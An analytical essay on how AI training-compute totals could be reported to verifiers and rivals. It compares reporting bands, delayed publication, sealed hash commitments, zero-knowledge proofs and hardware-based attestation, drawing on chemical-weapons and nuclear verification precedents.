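Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 5×10^25 FLOP, and developers report in tenfold bands. A developer that used 2×10^25 FLOP and one that used 8×10^25 would both report 10^25 to 10^26. Only the first complied, but a verifier couldn't tell that from the declarations. The verifier would have to ask both for exact figures, unless developers could prove that a total was under the limit without revealing the total.

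The edges of the bands therefore have to fall on the thresholds. The EU's two main compute thresholds are both powers of ten: 10^25 FLOP for the strictest obligations and 10^23 as a guide to whether a model counts as general-purpose. But the documentation form doesn't include a rule for finding an order of magnitude. If developers round down to a power of ten, the band called 10^24 ends at the 10^25 threshold, as it should. If they round to the nearest power on a logarithmic scale, DeepSeek-V3's 3.4×10^24 becomes 10^25, and the band called 10^25 runs from 3.2×10^24 to 3.2×10^25, with the threshold in the middle. Adding a sentence to the instructions that tells developers to round down would fix this.

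Limits can also change. The Commission can revise the 10^25 threshold as technology advances, and a treaty might lower its limit as better algorithms make smaller runs more capable. If a limit dropped from 10^26 to 5×10^25, every old report of 10^25 to 10^26 would become ambiguous. Asking developers to report again using the new limit would show whether they comply, but it would also split the band. A developer that had kept within the old limit would then reveal whether its total was between 10^25 and 5×10^25 or between 5×10^25 and 10^26, and the upper range spans only a factor of 2.

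Bands are of little use for limits that compare two totals. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, describes one such limit: a company that modifies another developer's model may take on the obligations of a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original is in the band from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, a third of it could be anything from 3.3×10^24 to 3.3×10^25. If the modification is in the band below, the bands would not show whether it exceeds that third. The guidelines include simpler thresholds for companies that cannot find out or estimate the original figure, and a regime based on bands would need something similar.

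Bands create a less obvious problem when inspectors compare a declaration with chip records. In the compute accounting that Scher and Thiergart examine, inspectors look for enough unexplained chip work to hide a forbidden run. If the chips performed 10^26 FLOP in a quarter and the developer declared one run of 10^25 to 10^26, the declared run could account for anywhere from a tenth of the work to all of it. If it accounted for only a tenth, the remaining 9×10^25 FLOP would be enough for a second run well above the limit of 5×10^25. A band is nearly useless for this purpose, so inspectors need the exact total even if everyone else gets the band.

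Finally, developers whose totals are near the edge of a band may report the wrong band by mistake. If totals are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the 30 per cent error that the Commission allows could move about 27 per cent of those in a tenfold band across an edge. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, notes that compute is difficult to estimate for complex architectures and that standard methods are needed. Without them, two developers with identical runs near an edge could report different bands.

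### A precedent in chemical weapons control

The Chemical Weapons Convention has used bands for decades. Some chemicals that could be used in weapons also have large civilian uses, and companies regard their production figures as commercial secrets. For one group of these chemicals, known as Schedule 3, the Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires states to declare every plant site that makes more than 30 tonnes of a chemical in a year, and to give the amount in one of five ranges: 30 to 200 tonnes, 200 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000, 10,000 to 100,000, and above 100,000.

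The two lowest edges match limits in the Chemical Weapons Convention. A site has to declare above 30 tonnes, and inspectors may visit it above 200, so they can tell from the range alone whether it qualifies for an inspection. The 200-tonne edge serves the same purpose for another group of plants, which make certain chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. The ranges are also narrower near these limits, where the top of each range is five to seven times the bottom, than higher up, where it is ten times the bottom.

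The treaty also entitles other states to less detail than its secretariat receives. Other states can ask the secretariat for a list of the declared Schedule 3 sites, with their names, locations and chemicals, but the treaty does not require the list to include production ranges. The secretariat receives the range for each site and the exact national total for each chemical. If a country has only one plant making a chemical, the national total reveals that plant's output, much as one exact field in the EU form reveals the others.

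The analogy is imperfect because 200 tonnes of a chemical will be as dangerous next year as it is now, while the compute needed for a dangerous model falls as algorithms improve. An AI treaty would therefore have to move the edges of its bands far more often, and it would face the problem of split bands each time.

### Threefold or tenfold

Narrower bands would help the verifier but also reveal more to rivals. A convenient choice is to split each tenfold band at about 3.2 times its lower edge, which makes each half a little over threefold and keeps the original edges at powers of ten. The table compares the two widths with an exact total, using the earlier examples.

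| | Exact total | About threefold | Tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters known to within a factor of (two standard deviations) | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Annual growth from 5×10^25 to 3×10^26 FLOP in 18 months | 3.3 times | 1 to 4.6 times | 1 to 22 times |
| Length of a run of 3×10^26 FLOP on 200,000 chips | 43 days | 14 to 46 days | 14 to 145 days |
| Totals that a 30 per cent error could put in the wrong band | Not applicable | 54% | 27% |
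| Largest hidden second run, compared with the declared one | None | 2.2 times | 9 times |
| Time spent in a band at fivefold annual growth | Not applicable | 9 months | 17 months |

The choice makes almost no difference to how well a rival can estimate the model's size, but it does affect what the rival can learn about growth and efficiency. A threefold band already rules out the fastest growth rates. If the totals for the two models that scored 70 and 60 per cent fell in the same threefold band, a rival could still infer that the first developer was probably getting more from its compute, but not how much more. The large differences between individual models would make that conclusion unreliable even with exact totals.

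The narrower band leaves much less room for a hidden run, but more than half of all declarations would be close enough to an edge that a permitted error could move them across it. The developer would also cross an edge twice as often, and each crossing gives rivals a nearly exact value. If the purpose is to hide growth and efficiency from rivals, tenfold bands seem the better choice, provided that inspectors can see the exact total when they need to compare it with chip records.

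A treaty could also vary the width of its bands, as the chemical weapons ranges do, with narrow bands near a limit and wide ones elsewhere. With a limit of 5×10^25 FLOP and a band from 4 to 5×10^25, the verifier would know when a developer was getting close. But a developer in that band would reveal its total more precisely than the Commission's 30 per cent margin requires.

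## Delayed, sealed and yes-or-no reporting

Reporting the compute total as a band makes it less exact for every reader. A reporting regime can instead keep the figure exact and control when each reader sees it, or let the developer answer a single yes-or-no question about it.

### How quickly a total goes out of date

Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At that rate, if a regulator waits a year to publish a frontier model's total, that total will be a fifth of the current frontier, and after two years it will be a twenty-fifth.

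A rival can correct for this by extrapolating. Suppose a developer declares 6×10^25 FLOP and the regulator publishes the figure a year later. If the rival assumes that the developer's compute grew fivefold in that year, it would estimate 3×10^26 FLOP for the current run. If it thinks growth could have been anywhere from 2.5 to 10 times, its range for the current total is 1.5×10^26 to 6×10^26 FLOP. That is within a factor of 2 of the estimate, compared with the factor of 3 that Epoch AI allows for its best outside estimates. By the earlier measure, a rival that started with one of those outside estimates would still gain about 0.7 bits of information about the current total, compared with 5.7 bits from a current declaration.

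Under the same growth assumption, the extrapolation error reaches a factor of 3 after about 19 months. Beyond that, an old total is no more informative about the current run than a good outside estimate.

| Delay | Published total as a share of the frontier | Error in the extrapolation (factor either way) | What takes about as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 81% | 1.1 | A model's median time at the top of Epoch AI's index |
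| 4 months | 58% | 1.3 | Open-weight models' average lag behind closed ones |
| 7 months | 39% | 1.5 | Chinese models' average lag behind American ones |
| 1 year | 20% | 2 | GPT-4's time at the top of the index |
| 19 months | 8% | 3 | Nothing in particular |

The periods in the last column come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 tests into one score. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Another 17 models had taken the lead by June 2026, and they led for a median of about seven weeks. These figures probably understate how long a developer's advantage lasts, because Epoch AI counts a change of lead however small the increase in score. It also counts a developer overtaking itself, as OpenAI did when o1 replaced o1-mini in December 2024.

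A seven-week delay would therefore often protect the launch of a leading model, provided the delay began at launch. It would do little to hide the scale of the developer's training, because the published total would still be about four-fifths of the frontier.

The further behind a competitor is, the longer the delay must be to make the figure useless to it. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and by as much as 14, according to Epoch AI. A company seven months behind is about to attempt what the leader has already done, so a seven-month-old total would show it how much compute the leader needed for that step. Epoch AI puts the average gap between open-weight and closed models at four months since January 2026. A delay of about 18 months would be longer than all of these gaps and would also remove most of the value of extrapolation.

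It also matters when the delay starts. Epoch AI estimates that training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, and that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile. If a developer filed at the start of a nine-month run and then took seven months after training to release the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, a one-year delay counted from the filing would end four months before the launch. Counting from the release avoids this, but the regime would then need a final publication date for models that developers never release.

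### Early notice for the verifier, later publication for everyone else

A verifier that must be able to stop a run needs notice before the run starts. In the earlier example, a run of 3×10^26 FLOP on 200,000 chips took 43 days. If the verifier received the figure seven weeks after training began, the run would already be over.

Acting after a model has been trained is a poor substitute for acting earlier. A fine may deter the next violation, but it doesn't remove the model. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that people can copy a finished model's weights without anyone noticing and then run the model on consumer chips.

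The simplest way to reconcile the two needs is to give the verifier the total before the public sees it. The developer sends the exact total and the planned start date to the verifier in confidence before training. The verifier can compare the total with a limit, ask questions or order a halt. It publishes the total 18 months after the model's release. The EU's two-week notification could serve as the confidential report, but a verifier that wanted to prevent a run would need to receive it before training began.

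The developer has to trust everyone at the verifier who can read the notice, as well as the security of the verifier's computers. One leak before publication removes the benefit of the delay. The design suits a domestic regulator much better than two states that verify each other, because one state's verifier may pass the figure to its own companies.

If each figure appears exactly 18 months after the developer filed it, anyone can work out the filing date. Publishing a whole year's figures on one day hides most of that information. Outsiders also can't tell whether the published figure is the one the developer originally filed. A sealed commitment is useful for checking this.

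### Sealing the figure

The model for sealed declarations comes from nuclear disarmament. The United States wanted North Korea to declare all its nuclear sites and weapons at the start of negotiations, but the declaration would have given the United States a list of targets if the talks failed. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, proposed that North Korea commit to a complete declaration on the first day by handing over only a short code, then reveal the declaration piece by piece. North Korea, not a third party, would hold the declaration.

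The code comes from a hash function, a calculation that turns a message of any length into a string of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same message always gives the same hash, and a slightly different message gives a very different one. With a secure function, nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to a random message or find two messages with the same hash. A developer could therefore publish the hash of its total now and the total itself later. Anyone could then hash the total and check that the result matches the published hash.

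In this bare form, the seal would not keep the total secret, because a rival could guess it. A total given to two significant figures has only 90 possible values in each order of magnitude, from 1.0 to 9.9. If the rival is confident that the total is between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, it has only 270 values to test, and an ordinary computer can hash them all and find the match almost instantly. Including the start date would raise the number to about 98,600 for a known year, which is still easy to test. A stronger hash function would not help, because the rival never has to reverse it.

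The remedy is to add a long random value that only the developer knows:

seal = Hash(total, random value)

With a 128-bit random value, the rival has about 3×10^38 values to try for each of the 270 totals. To open the seal, the developer reveals both the total and the random value. Philippe and colleagues also include a second random number, which the inspectors supply. It proves that the declaring state made the commitment after receiving the number, rather than reusing an old commitment, but it hides nothing from the inspectors.

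A single seal lets a developer reveal only everything or nothing. Philippe and colleagues allow partial opening by nesting one message inside another. For training compute, the outer message could contain the band and a hash of an inner message that gives the exact total. The inner message could also contain a hash of a breakdown by training stage. Each layer would need its own random value.

They also combine many declarations in a Merkle tree, in which a computer hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains. The state publishes only that final hash. To open one entry, the state reveals the entry and the few other hashes needed to recalculate the final one, and everything else stays sealed. Each entry again needs its own random value, because opening an entry reveals its neighbour's hash and a rival could otherwise guess the entry that produced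 it.

Philippe and colleagues drew a grid of 151,200 points over a map of North Korea and gave every point an entry. Analysts expected only 100 to 200 sites, so nearly all the entries would record no site. From outside, these entries look the same as those that record a site, so the final hash doesn't reveal the number of sites.

An adaptation for AI could use one entry per data centre per week. A developer with 20 data centres would file 1,040 entries a year, most of them recording that no declarable run took place. If the verifier suspected an undeclared run in one data centre in June, it could challenge the developer to open those entries. Inspectors could then check any run that had been declared, and an empty entry would lead to a special inspection. Because the developer could not predict the challenges, it would have good reason to declare every run from the start. Each new filing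 could also include a hash of the last signed one, which would stop the developer from changing earlier filings unnoticed.

The main weakness of this design is that a developer can seal a false figure. The seal only prevents later changes, so a developer that used 8×10^25 FLOP could seal 2×10^25. Inspectors in North Korea could open a storage building and count warheads, but a finished training run leaves only a model and records. The developer would therefore also have to seal its chip records, and inspectors would need some assurance that those records were genuine.

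A developer could also refuse to open the seal. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can presume that an uncooperative party has broken the rules, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. The seal can also fail if the hash function is weak. Researchers have found two documents with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function, and a developer with such a pair could later choose which one to reveal. Philippe and colleagues suggest letting each side propose a function and combining the two so that the seal holds if either is secure. Compute totals go out of date within a couple of years, so they don't need to stay secret for as long as a warhead inventory does.

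On its own, a seal gives the verifier nothing to act on until the developer opens it, so it suits an agreement that relies on later punishment. It can also accompany a confidential notice, where the developer gives the exact total to the regulator and publishes only the seal. When the figure comes out 18 months later, everyone can check that neither the developer nor the regulator has changed it. This would cost almost nothing, and a regulator could adopt it now.

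### Proving that the total is below a limit

If a treaty sets a limit, the verifier may need only a yes or no. Suppose a rival considers any total from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP equally likely on a logarithmic scale, and the limit is 5×10^25. Learning that the total is below the limit gives the rival 1.5 bits of information, while learning the total to two significant figures would give about 6.7. A rival that already expected the developer to comply would learn almost nothing from the yes.

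Yes-or-no reporting works only if the verifier cannot choose the limit for each question. This range contains 180 possible totals at two significant figures, and each well-chosen question would rule out about half of those that remain, so eight answers would be enough to find the right one. A treaty should therefore fix the limits in advance.

A developer could give the yes-or-no answer with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, combine such proofs with sealed declarations to show that a state is keeping to treaty limits on warheads. Similarly, a developer could seal its compute total and prove that the total is below 5×10^25 FLOP. The verifier would have to trust the mathematics and the software, but not the developer's arithmetic.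 But the proof would still be valid if the sealed total were false.

Closing that gap means proving that the training itself took place as declared, which takes far more computation. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving a single step of one lightweight kind of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. That is about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving the 43-day run would take nearly 120 years on the same chips. The overhead might be even higher for full pre-training, since this fine-tuning method changes only a small set of added parameters. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) also describes training as much harder to prove than a model's answers, because training is long and often random, and each step depends on the last.

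Newer methods save time by proving less. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof that a model reaches a claimed level of performance on text chosen by an auditor. The computation it requires doesn't depend on the number of training steps, and Xia and colleagues report a time of about two minutes for the operations it covers in a 13-billion-parameter model. But the proof shows nothing about total training compute, and the verifier has to know the model's architecture and can calculate the number of parameters from it. For a developer that wants to hide its model's size, using this proof would be worse than declaring the compute total.

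The alternative is to have trusted hardware produce the answer. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose putting each AI chip, or a group of chips, in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors what goes in and out. This processor keeps signed records of the operations behind each intermediate result and passes them along with the result. The system can then trace the records back to the model's random starting parameters, add up the total compute, and release only a signed statement that it is below the limit.

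The raw records go in and a single statement comes out. This method takes far fewer resources than a mathematical proof, but everyone has to trust the chips, the enclosure, the software and the factories that made them. It could also miss compute used to produce the training data. For example, if a large model writes training text on other machines, the total will leave out that model's compute unless the records follow the text. Petrie and colleagues think this problem can probably be solved.

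A statement about one model also doesn't rule out a second, forbidden one. Ruling that out would require accounting for the compute used on all the developer's chips. The hardware could combine these records too, so the verifier wouldn't have to see them.

These proofs and statements describe computation that has already happened, so they can't replace notice of a planned run. Hardware could instead stop any run that reached the limit, and the verifier would not need to know about the run. But whoever controlled the hardware's rules would gain power over other people's chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring several states to approve any change to them, but acknowledge that governments could still see binding rules as violating their sovereignty.

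### Letting only the verdict leave

Some checks are too complicated for an automatic yes-or-no answer, such as judging whether an unusual record is an error or a hidden run. For these, Petrie and colleagues suggest letting the verifier's representative read detailed records in a controlled room, under the developer's supervision, and leave with only what they can remember.

This would protect model weights, which nobody can memorise, but not a compute total, because an inspector could remember two figures and an exponent. If the total is the secret, a machine has to read the records, and the inspector should see only the result of the check. Petrie and colleagues raise the possibility of using an AI agent as the inspector, since it could stay in the room after the inspection.

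Shavit's proposal is an early design for such a check. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights held in the chip's memory. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, and for each snapshot the developer supplies a hash of the matching transcript. The two sides then securely check together that training from the transcript would have produced the snapshot. They can also use the transcript to calculate the run's compute and compare it with a limit.

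A fairly small sample can be enough. If an undeclared run used a tenth of a developer's chips and each of those chips saved a snapshot, a random sample of 30 of the developer's chips would include at least one of those about 96 per cent of the time. A run that used 1 per cent of the chips would need a sample of about 300 for a similar chance.

Baker and colleagues propose doing this kind of analysis on small clusters of chips that both sides can physically guard. The cluster would take in the developer's records and output a verdict, but both sides would have to trust the cluster. The check fails if the developer has unregistered chips or can invent a transcript that passes. Baker and colleagues list the second problem as unsolved. The method also detects violations after the fact. Shavit aims to find forbidden runs from the past few months, so catching a 43-day run in progress would require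 frequent inspections.

### How ready the technology is

Confidential notices and sealed commitments need no new hardware. For the other designs, the closest existing technology is confidential computing, in which a chip encrypts data to protect it from other people with access to the machine and can sign a statement about its own configuration. Baker and colleagues say some versions are already common because they improve security. When Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025, the versions on AI chips did not yet support work spread over several chips, and a frontier training run needs many thousands. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would support such work.

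Even a version that worked at that scale might not satisfy two hostile states. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that manufacturers design commercial security for weaker attackers and often rush it to market. States might also suspect deliberate weaknesses, as people have in two encryption standards that the US National Security Agency may have influenced. One remedy is to put two monitoring processors in each enclosure, one from each side, and have the device shut down if they disagree. Both sides would still have to trust the enclosure, whose security is harder to verify than software's.

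Factories would need monitoring as well. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking perhaps one finished device in a thousand for extensive testing. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, testers would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their system is feasible, but they expect a highly secure one to take several years. They describe the individual uses, including the compute statements, as rough sketches and are not sure that all of them would work. Shavit presents his framework as a high-level design with a list of unsolved problems. He says the framework will need changes or more modest goals if some of these problems prove unsolvable. He also notes that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, many without the necessary security features.

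Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the hardware-based methods until research has advanced considerably. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. A treaty signed soon would therefore have to rely mostly on confidential notices, seals, whistleblowers and interviews. Hardware-based confirmation that compute is below a limit could be added later.

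### What the filings themselves reveal

All these designs hide the contents of a declaration better than its existence. If developers have to file only above a threshold, rivals who see a published seal can infer that a large run has begun or is coming. They could start preparing for a launch without learning the total. Over several years, the number of filings would also show how often a developer trains a large model.

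Regular filing solves most of this. If every developer sends one hash on the first of each month, whether or not it has anything to declare, the date and number of filings reveal nothing. The empty entries in Philippe and colleagues' tree serve the same purpose. But a 43-day run that began the day after a filing could be 70 per cent complete by the next one. If a verifier needs advance notice, each confidential filing would have to cover runs planned for at least the following month.

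A challenge can also reveal what the verifier suspects, for example if it asks about one data centre in one week. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes using public random numbers to select missile silos that a state must show to be empty. A verifier could choose most of its compute challenges the same way and mix in those based on real suspicions. It would have to limit the number of challenges, though, because every opened entry that contains a run discloses a compute total.

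The table compares the designs with immediate publication and with bands. It assumes that nobody leaks the confidential information and that the hardware works.

| Design | What a rival learns | What the verifier can check |
|---|---|---|
| Exact total, published before training | The total, its growth and the timing of the run | The planned total against any limit; later, the total against chip records |
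| Tenfold band, published before training | The order of magnitude and roughly when the developer changes band | Only limits that fall on the edge of a band |
| Confidential notice, published 18 months after release | Nothing at first; later, the exact total of an old model | The same as with an exact published total |
| Sealed commitment, opened on a set date or on challenge | That a filing exists, unless filings are regular; the total once the seal is open | Nothing before opening; afterwards, that the figure is unchanged and agrees with chip records |
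| Zero-knowledge proof about a sealed total | That the total is below the limit | That the sealed figure is below the limit, but not that it is true |
| Signed statement from trusted hardware | That the total is below the limit | That the recorded compute is below the limit, during or after the run |
| Check in a secure facility | The verdict, and the total if a human inspector sees it and passes it on | The declaration against detailed training and chip records, usually after the run |
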